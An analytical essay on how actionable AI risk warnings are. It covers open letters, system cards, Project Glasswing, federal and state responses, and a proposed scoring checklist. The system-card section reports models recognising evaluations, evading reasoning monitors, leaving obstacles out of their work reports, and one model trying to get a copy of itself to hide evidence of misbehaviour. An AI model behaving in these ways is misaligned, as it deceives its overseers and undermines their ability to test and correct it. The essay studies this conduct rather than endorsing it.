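An evaluator inside a company can describe one test in detail because only a few colleagues have to agree on the wording. The organiser of an open letter needs hundreds of people to sign the same text. Each added detail gives somebody a reason not to sign, but a vague letter makes it easier for a government or company to do nothing.

### What each detail costs

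Suppose a nonprofit wants its government to license the largest AI training runs. All 1,000 experts on its list would sign a statement that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should make preventing one a priority. Only 600 would still sign if the statement mentioned licences. If it also put the product safety regulator in charge of licensing, 120 of those would drop out, and 144 of the remaining 480 would think a deadline of next December unrealistic.

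| The experts ask the government to | Signatures | What a minister could do and claim to have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI risk a priority | 1,000 | Give a speech, fund a study or pass a law |
| License the largest training runs | 600 | Promise licences one day, from some office or other |
| Have the product safety regulator issue the licences | 480 | Give the regulator the power but no starting date |
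| Start by next December | 336 | Start on time |

Suppose the minister has a 60% chance of discussing a letter with the vague sentence and all 1,000 names, and a 30% chance of discussing one with the full request and 336 names. A discussion has a 2% chance of leading to licensing if the letter is vague and a 10% chance if it contains the full request. The overall chance of licensing is 1.2% with the vague sentence and 3% with the full request, so the nonprofit should accept the shorter list.

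But the people who drop out may include the heads of the three largest AI companies. If the minister has only a 10% chance of discussing the full request without their signatures, the chance of licensing falls to 1%, slightly lower than with the vague sentence. It makes sense for an organiser, before drafting anything, to ask the few people whose names matter most what they would sign.

A specific request might also make the signatories look like campaigners. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. Readers trusted the scientist less when the post called for more nuclear power stations, but not when it called for limits on emissions from coal plants. This suggests that experts can ask for some specific policies, though not all, without losing credibility.

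### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, the best-known example of a vague text with important signatories. The 22-word statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

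Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or what to do about them could still sign together. He did not want to push a "menu of 30 potential interventions", which he thought would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He also worried that people would object to small details, and hoped the statement would inspire others to think about policies. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he called for guardrails, new institutions and an international effort like the one countries had made on nuclear war, but signatories did not have to agree with these proposals.

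The sentence appealed to people who agreed on little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, said that it sounded true both to people like him and to people who thought the problem was more or less under control. Sam Altman had found too little technical detail in the pause letter of March 2023, but he signed this sentence, which had none. David Meyer (2023) suggests in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that company leaders liked the sentence because it left their options open.

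Some people objected even to the 22-word statement. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype" that distracted the public from biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Critics like Baker could not sign the statement because it mentioned "extinction". The organisers of the 2025 call for AI red lines decided not to centre their text on extinction, because they expected most heads of state to refuse.

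Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators may be different, since a committee that spends months on extinction has less time for problems like biased hiring software.

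Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, objected that some of the signatories could act themselves. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, she compared them to an American president asking someone to please issue an executive order. She said people would know the letters weren't theatre when the signatories quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres.

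That is a lot to ask of a company with rivals. But the three chief executives, who gave up little by signing, could have made a smaller promise in the same document, such as letting outsiders test every new model before release.

That November, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a very different letter. It told the directors that the employees might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors left. Investors were also pressing the board, so the employees were not solely responsible. But they had asked a small group for a specific decision, and they could carry out their threat.

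### What reached official speeches

This effect is easy to trace because several leaders repeated the extinction statement. In June 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament that September. She then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which summarises climate science for governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in October, a week before he hosted the first AI safety summit.

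Quoting a warning in a speech doesn't show that it changed a decision. Von der Leyen went on to praise the EU's AI Act, but the Commission had proposed that law in 2021. In 2018, France and Canada had already suggested a panel like the IPCC for AI. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared, and his office's account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats.

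The same problem arises in Washington. Roose notes that the same three executives met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that May, and that Altman then asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had called for an international AI safety body. The statement may have sped up some of what followed, but politicians were already paying attention to AI. On the scale used for Mill Street, the statement helped keep AI on the agenda, but no changed decision can fairly be credited to it alone.

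### Thirty words and 34 principles

A short text can be specific. "Never let an AI model launch a nuclear weapon" is nine words long, and a general could obey or disobey it. National AI strategies are much longer but can still be vague.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is only eight words longer than the extinction statement, but its signatories ask for much more: a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute, which also organised the pause letter, recruited an unusual coalition of signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (Barack Obama's national security adviser), Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates.

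The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Yet the total was far higher, with more than 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety. The institute let any member of the public sign, while the extinction statement was mainly for experts and public figures, so the higher total does not mean that a ban is more popular than a vague sentence. The executives' absence shows that the extra detail lost some support, which the totals can't show.

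The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. In the institute's announcement, its president, Max Tegmark, says that experts want to ban superintelligence, while the AI researcher Stuart Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the earlier pause letter about their motives. Many did not expect a pause to happen, and relatively few were mainly worried about a threat to humanity's survival. So a signature on even a fairly specific request is poor evidence that the person wants exactly that.

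In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts an argument over the two conditions for lifting the ban. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected to the safety condition because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed the drafters had added the condition to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. Even if he is right, drafters can guess wrong about which words will lose them a signature, and asking beforehand takes little effort.

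Tegmark defended the lack of detail by pointing out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. Both are right about different stages, because campaigners can establish that something is wrong without a definition, but inspectors need one to enforce a ban.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped organise a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It contains 34 principles under five themes, and its supporters include teachers' and actors' unions, religious groups and Bannon again, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Some of it is as vague as the extinction statement. Hardly anyone would object to one of the themes, "keeping humans in charge". But the coalition also makes requests specific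 enough for a legislator's staff to start drafting, such as mandatory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

The 34 principles attracted a coalition, so added detail does not always reduce the number of signatures. The coalition probably held together because its members wanted different things and could each get something. An actors' union that cares about labels has little reason to oppose a rule about legal personhood, and a church that cares about personhood may not mind a rule about labels. Adding a demand can then bring in more supporters than it drives away. Whittaker, who had dismissed the 2023 statement, endorsed this one.

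Such breadth also has drawbacks. Dawn names no AI company among the supporters, which is unsurprising because one of the demands could lead to prison sentences for their executives. A government can also adopt only the easiest demand, such as labelling, and say it has listened. The coalition could make this harder by saying which three principles it wants adopted first.

### "Pace" or "stop"

Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both think AI could kill everyone, but they disagreed about the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI employees. Mowshowitz called it masterful in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Soares went through it clause by clause and called it soft-pedalling.

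Mowshowitz thinks the letter's drafters could not have said more without losing signatures. He credits their decisions to ask for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, to write "pace" instead of "pause", and not to spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary or that AI might kill everyone.

Soares's objections began with the first sentence: "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". By his account, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes.

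Soares's most serious criticism is of the phrase "emerging risks". He suspects that an ordinary reader will think of models that escape from tests and hack other companies, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. He also complains that "security measures" and "oversight" make it sound as if normal methods can manage the problem, when he expects both to be futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

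Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and prefers Soares's version of the sentence, but thinks many fewer people would have signed a statement that said "stop". Soares was glad the statement existed and praised its frankness about automated research. They mostly disagree about whether the additional signatures justified the weaker wording.

The signatories' comments suggest that Mowshowitz is at least partly right about "stop". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow down to survive a deadly race, and he would probably have signed something stronger. A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Ball, who had refused the 2025 statement and had since joined OpenAI, was proud to sign this one because it committed him only to having a plan. But nobody knows how many of the 1,200 signatories would have refused to sign a call to stop. If only 50 would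 have, Soares has the better case.

Beneath the main text, the organisers could have added a stronger sentence calling for an option to stop, and let each signatory choose whether to tick it. Officials would then have seen both the full list and the number who wanted that option. The comments section was a poor substitute, because only 70 of 1,134 signatories had used it on launch day.

Soares's worry about readers is harder to answer, because a request can be misread in a way that makes it useless. An official who takes "emerging risks" to mean escaped test models may pay for better test environments and think that is enough. Careful wording doesn't protect against hostile readers either. Mowshowitz observes that many opponents immediately ignored the difference between preparing for a slowdown and starting one.

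### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten managers each privately think a launch should wait, but each believes the other nine are happy with it. All ten keep quiet and the launch goes ahead. If they learn of one another's doubts, any of them can speak up without expecting to be alone, even though they have learned nothing new about the product.

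The Center for AI Safety gives this as one of its reasons for publishing the 2023 statement. Hendrycks believed that many people in AI expressed concern only in private, and described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

Learning how many others share a view can change what people do. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most of the young married men surveyed in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, thought women should be able to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Of those, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, the wives of the men who had learned the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

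Those men learned the results of a survey, which counts people on both sides, whereas a list of signatures counts only supporters. By one estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of its launch. A worried engineer at OpenAI might be encouraged by the hundreds who signed or discouraged by the 97% of colleagues who had not, though many of those colleagues may never have seen the letter. An anonymous survey of the same staff would have been more informative, and the organisers could have published the results alongside the names.

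Surveys could also show whether a statement had created common knowledge. Researchers would ask AI employees, before and after the statement, what they thought of the risk and what they believed their colleagues thought. If the statement worked, the guesses about colleagues would become more accurate, even if nobody's own opinion changed. No one appears to have done this for any of the AI letters.

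Showing that a statement had made concern respectable would take different evidence. One sign would be people speaking publicly for the first time and citing the statement as their reason. Geoffrey Hinton doesn't count, because he had left Google to speak freely before the 2023 statement came out. Another sign would be fewer signatories hiding their names. On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, which suggests that many employees still saw some risk in signing. A much smaller share on the next letter would be mildly encouraging.

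A broad statement can also make a later, specific proposal more likely to succeed. In the licensing example, the full request had a 1% chance of success without the company heads. Suppose they had signed a vague statement a year earlier, and it had raised the chance that the minister would discuss the full request from 10% to 25%. If someone then wrote the full request, the chance of licensing would be 2.5%, about twice what the vague statement could achieve alone.

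Something like this may have happened in 2026. Amodei reused the July statement's wording in the title of his September plan, and Bores and colleagues used the same phrase in their appeal to the companies. The borrowed phrase shows that they had read the statement, but not that they would otherwise have stayed quiet. The legislators themselves pointed to AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies, and Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in what AI could do. A dated draft or e-mail showing that an official took up the subject because of the signatures would be much better evidence.

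An early letter can also hinder later ones. Mowshowitz didn't sign the pause letter but was glad in 2023 that it existed, which he now regrets. He thinks it weakened the extinction statement, and that opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted a pause. An early letter might also help a later one. Altman signed the extinction statement two months after criticising the pause letter, and a statement with no request may have looked more moderate by comparison.

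## System cards and release decisions

A system card doesn't need the agreement of hundreds of signatories, so it can be as detailed as its writers want. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. But the card usually comes out with the model, after most release decisions have been made.

### From a test to a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company repeatedly tests a model before customers can use it. During training, staff save copies of the model and test them, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Specialists write up the results and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the new model changes the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk, taking into account safeguards such as programs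 that monitor conversations for dangerous requests. The company decides who will get the model and publishes the card.

Even after a company has chosen a threshold, deciding whether a result crosses it can take a lot of judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its researchers found that scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where they split the trend line. Most of that range is above two, yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The people who made the latest advances said in interviews that AI had given them little help. Staff reported being roughly four times as productive with the new model, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the speed of research, because experiments also need computing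 power.

Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It told outside reviewers more about the advances but did not publish the details, so everyone else has to rely on its account.

Outside testers have their best chance of changing a model before its release. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what followed. SecureBio sent its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model had rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and the model now refused every such request. It went on sale on November 17.

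Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so OpenAI repaired a second layer of protection rather than a hole customers could have used. Refusing the same requests after the repair also doesn't show that the model would refuse differently worded ones. But SecureBio had a specific finding, a single recipient who could fix the problem, and 18 days before the release. The public read about it on December 2, two weeks after the model went on sale.

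After release, a system card can still help customers decide how to use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to do things the user hadn't asked for, though it seldom did. A customer who reads that might not let the model delete files. Tests can also produce warnings for third parties. While OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers.

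Companies sometimes correct a system card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after six days, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caveat helps people decide how far to trust the model, but customers already had the model when OpenAI added it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

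The most important results in the Mythos card were about hacking. With little human steering, the model could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and browsers, and often turn them into working attacks. In one test, Anthropic gave it 50 types of crash in the Firefox 147 browser, with five attempts at each, and asked it to exploit them to run its own code. It succeeded far more reliably than the company's earlier models. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which a later version of Firefox had already fixed, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the model still did better than its predecessors.

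In outside tests, the model completed an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, on a simulated company network with weak defenses. It failed against a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed test environment).

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally and gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason. According to a footnote, the company's safety framework did not require this decision. The framework's tests covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and automated research, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The hacking finding changed the decision even though no trigger in the framework covered it. If Anthropic had preferred to sell the model to everyone, with its usual safeguards, it could have done so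 without breaking its own rules.

Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners were to use the model to "find and fix vulnerabilities or weaknesses in their foundational systems", as quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*, which adds that more than 40 other organisations also got access.

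Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, or over 200 a day. People could no longer check and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

| Date in 2026 | Finding | Addressee | Action |
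|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 24 | Early signs that the model would be unusually capable | Anthropic's own staff | Review its behaviour for 24 hours before wide internal use |
| By April 7 | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Anthropic's management | Withhold it from general release |
| April 7 | The same | About 50 organisations | Use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems |
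| May 22 | Over 10,000 serious flaws, arriving faster than people can handle them | Partners and software maintainers | Check, disclose and patch them |

On the scale used for Mill Street, Anthropic's restriction counts as a changed decision. The evidence is better than usual because the company gave the finding as its reason and had never before published a card for a model without releasing the model generally. It may also have had commercial reasons. But the company that made the discovery also controlled the model, so nobody had to persuade a reluctant outsider. The partners' response is a better test of whether a warning can change other people's decisions, although this warning was unusually easy to follow because acting on it protected their own software.

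Federal agencies must fix each flaw in CISA's catalogue by a set date, but Glasswing partners had no deadline, and a partner with 200 new flaws had to decide for itself which to fix first. Finding 10,000 flaws does not show that harm has fallen, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is patched. An organisation outside the project could read the system card but not use the model, so it could do little more than install other people's fixes faster.

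### The federal response

The US government was slower to settle on a response. In May the administration called off a planned order on model review, so there is no official text showing what evidence the order relied on.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives only a general reason, that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", and mentions no model, company or test result. But some of its instructions closely fit the Glasswing findings. Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry to confirm software flaws and coordinate patches, work that Anthropic had described as the bottleneck 11 days earlier. He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI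 tools for defence. Mythos Preview seems likely to have influenced the order, but the text doesn't establish that it did.

The order gives officials fairly actionable instructions, with named offices and deadlines of 30 or 60 days. It requires much less of developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

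The administration could still compel companies to act, because the order's ban on licensing applied only to its section on frontier models and another clause preserved agencies' existing legal authority. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. That summer the government used export controls to make the company suspend Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks. The use of export controls shows how officials were able to stop the models, but it doesn't show which finding, if any, persuaded them to do so.

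The delay for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less severe. In its preview card of June 26, OpenAI reports that it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. This limited preview lasted about two weeks, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the general release is dated July 9.

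The company's own safety framework doesn't explain that delay either. OpenAI had rated the three GPT-5.6 models "High" for hacking, below the top level of "Critical", because the stronger two could find flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. OpenAI mentions the government's request in its introduction to the card but doesn't give the reason for it. Officials made the request before the card came out, so the warning that influenced them was the private briefing, not the public card.

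The voluntary framework was due on August 1, 60 days after the order, and the administration has not published it. Participating developers presumably know the terms, but members of Congress and rival companies cannot check whether a later model went through the process, or whether the government asked for a change and the developer refused. The classified tests have the same drawback, but the case for secrecy is stronger there because a detailed list of what a model can attack would also help attackers.

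### A model that notices the test

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the main findings was that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. This finding makes the other results harder to believe but, unlike a hacking score, doesn't describe a particular danger.

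A model might misbehave in 2% of the tasks it thinks are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time. If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise the same, they will see 0.2%, and the successor will look five times safer. If they still see 1%, the successor misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it thinks are real. Real models are unlikely to be so consistent, and a model that notices a test may behave no differently, but readers need some idea of how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour before they rely on the measured rate.

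After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) warned that much better behaviour in future models might be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thought that ordinary tests before release could not rule out such evasion, because ruling it out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

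GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on most alignment tests were about the same as its predecessor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads this as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His summary of the system card also shows that OpenAI responded differently to different findings. When the models became easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. The models also became more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and OpenAI's launch announcement describes instructions in Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Its list of main points includes no such repair for evaluation awareness.

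In some tests, the model had also become better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI doesn't seem to have any plan to fix this related problem. OpenAI had said in September, about GPT-6 Astra, that it took reduced monitorability seriously and was investigating, but it gave no date and named no result that would delay a release. Its September correction went slightly further by advising readers to interpret good results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, but readers have no way to calculate how much to adjust those results.

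The embedded evaluators that OpenAI announced in November may turn out to be the most useful response, because they could get the kind of access METR wanted. But OpenAI would have needed them for many other reasons, so they can't be credited to the finding.

OpenAI had more direct options. For GPT-5.6, it had removed the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write another. A model has less reason to suspect a test when the prompt comes from a real user. OpenAI used this method to forecast rates of disallowed content in text conversations. When it checked the method on an older model, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI would have to adapt the method for agents that run code. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead inhibited the model's internal representations of being in a test. OpenAI could have promised to repeat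 its main alignment tests with one of these methods whenever signs of test awareness rose above a stated level, and to wait for the results before release.

The lack of a threshold is only part of the explanation, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one. When a model has a dangerous hacking ability, the obvious remedy is to let fewer people use it. Doubt about the tests suggests more research, which a company can do while selling the product.

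### Whether readers can use a card

Researchers have tested whether better documents help people choose and judge AI systems, though not with frontier system cards. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) examines model cards, the shorter descriptions that accompany models on public download sites. Only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those copied their wording from a small set of other cards. The researchers built a tool that drafts a risk report from 450,000 model cards and about 600 real incidents. It ranks the risks, relates them to a particular use and suggests ways to reduce them.

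In a first study, 50 developers preferred these reports to standard cards. In a second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose a model for a specific application, and the reports led them to choose more carefully. The second result is better evidence that the reports could affect decisions, but the study doesn't show that participants chose safer models, and nobody's business depended on the choice.

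Length also matters. For *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 people either a full report on a proposed AI system or a short card about it, and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. The participants included developers, compliance specialists and members of the public. In all three groups, those with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. This is a good test of actionability because everyone had to take a position and defend it. By the same reasoning, a bank's security manager would probably do better with two pages on what Mythos Preview means for banks than with 240 pages on the model. OpenAI took a step in this direction by beginning its GPT-5.6 card with the five most important things to know, but it gave every kind of reader the same list.

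A short summary only helps if readers can check the evidence behind it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card had "barely any details" about an internal test of hallucination (a model making things up). OpenAI hadn't even said how many questions the test had. A score of 95% has a margin of error of about seven points if there were 40 questions and less than one point if there were 4,000. A hospital choosing between two models whose scores are three points apart would need to know the number of questions.

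### Reporting to a state

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to send some of this information to a particular office and to report serious incidents.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
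| Content | The date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | Much the same |

Unlike most AI warnings, these reports have a recipient, a date and fixed content. But California defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could need much of the 15-day reporting period to decide whether an incident meets these conditions.

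California also requires large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can publish it on the morning of the release, which leaves the state no time to respond. The same law could give more notice through another requirement, that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. On a quarterly schedule, the chance of a summary falling due during that time would be slightly less than even.

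Congress may override some of these rules. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

Neither state can block a release based on a report. California could make the internal summaries more useful by requiring one at least 14 days before any new frontier model goes on sale. SecureBio took four days to find a fault worth fixing, and OpenAI sent new versions a week later, so two weeks would be enough time for a state office to request and get a fix. The office would first need to hire people who could recognise such faults, or pay an outside group to look for them.

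## Seven AI warnings scored on one checklist

A state official who receives a developer's risk summary has to judge whether it contains anything to act on. Health educators have the same problem with patient leaflets, and in 2013 American researchers gave them a method for scoring those leaflets. With some changes, the method can also help people judge AI warnings.

### How health educators score a leaflet

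The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool gives a leaflet one score for how easily patients can understand it and another for its actionability. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which commissioned the tool, calls a leaflet actionable when people of varied backgrounds and levels of health literacy can tell from it what they can do.

*Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for Printable Materials (PEMAT-P)*, by Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, lists seven items for this score. The rater checks whether the writer names at least one action, addresses the reader directly, breaks the action into explicit steps, and supplies a tool, such as a menu planner, wherever one would help. The other three items cover instructions for any calculations, explanations of any charts, and pictures that make the advice easier to follow.

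Each item earns one point or none. AHRQ tells raters to award the point only if the leaflet meets the item at least 80% of the time. The score is the percentage of applicable items that earn a point. Five items apply to a flu leaflet without calculations or charts, so it scores 60% if it meets three and 80% if it meets four. The tool's developers treat 70% or less as poor, but this cut-off has no empirical basis, according to *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring in the Primary Prevention*. Because one item can move the flu leaflet from 60% to 80%, one rater's opinion about whether a map would have helped could decide whether it passes.

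The developers refined the items over four rounds of testing with untrained raters. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* reports that raters agreed well with one another, and that tests with consumers gave evidence that the tool measures what it is meant to. AHRQ warns that a high score does not guarantee a leaflet will work with a particular group of patients. Raters don't check accuracy, so a leaflet with clear steps for taking a useless medicine could score 100%.

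The items on naming an action, addressing the reader and giving explicit steps suit a policy warning with almost no changes. The item on tools suits some warnings, since a draft bill helps a congressional aide roughly as a menu planner helps a patient. Calculations, charts and pictures matter less to a minister with a staff. But the scale leaves out things that an institution needs. A patient already knows who has to act, so the rater doesn't check which of several offices should act, by what date, or whether anyone has to answer.

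### Eight items for an AI warning

The checklist below adds those missing items. It is new and untested, and another person might reasonably draw the line between "yes" and "partly" elsewhere.

| Item | Yes (1 point) | Partly (half a point) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What would happen, and how AI would bring it about | Only one of these |
| Likelihood | A number, or a term from a published scale | A phrase such as "real risk" |
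| Time | When the harm could come | Only when the technology will arrive, or that it already has |
| Addressee | One person, office or company | A group, or a whole government |
| Action | An act that outsiders could tell had happened | A general kind of act |
| Trigger or deadline | A date, a fixed period or an observable condition | "Now", or a condition that nobody has defined |
| Checkable evidence | Evidence that a reader could look up | Evidence that the writer mentions but doesn't identify |
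| Required reply | A request to accept or refuse by a date | A request for an answer, with no date |

Anything less earns no points, so "may" or "could" doesn't count as stating a likelihood. All eight items apply to every document, so the maximum is eight points. As with leaflets, the scorer considers only the text. For a letter or statement, that means the words people signed, without the introduction, comments or press release. A system card is too long to score as a whole, so the score for Claude Mythos Preview covers only the hacking finding and what Anthropic did about it.

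The texts come from the organisations that published them, including the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and *Statement on Superintelligence*, except for "We Must Act Now", which is printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The last column uses the scale of results from Mill Street.

| Document | Yes | Partly | No | Score | Furthest result shown |
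|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety: extinction statement, 2023 | None | Hazard: "extinction from AI" | The other seven | 0.5 | A place on the agenda |
| Future of Life Institute: Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Action: "a prohibition" | Hazard: "superintelligence". Trigger: "broad scientific consensus", "strong public buy-in" | Likelihood, time, addressee, evidence, reply | 2 | Attention |
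| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Hazard: "beyond our ability to understand or control". Likelihood: "a real risk". Time: "close to automating AI research". Addressee: "the U.S. government". Action: "support an international effort" | Trigger, evidence, reply | 2.5 | A place on the agenda |
| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Hazard: "large-scale job displacement" | Time: "over the next 10 years". Addressee: "Economists, policymakers and technology leaders". Action: "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions". Deadline: "now" | Likelihood, evidence, reply | 3 | Attention |
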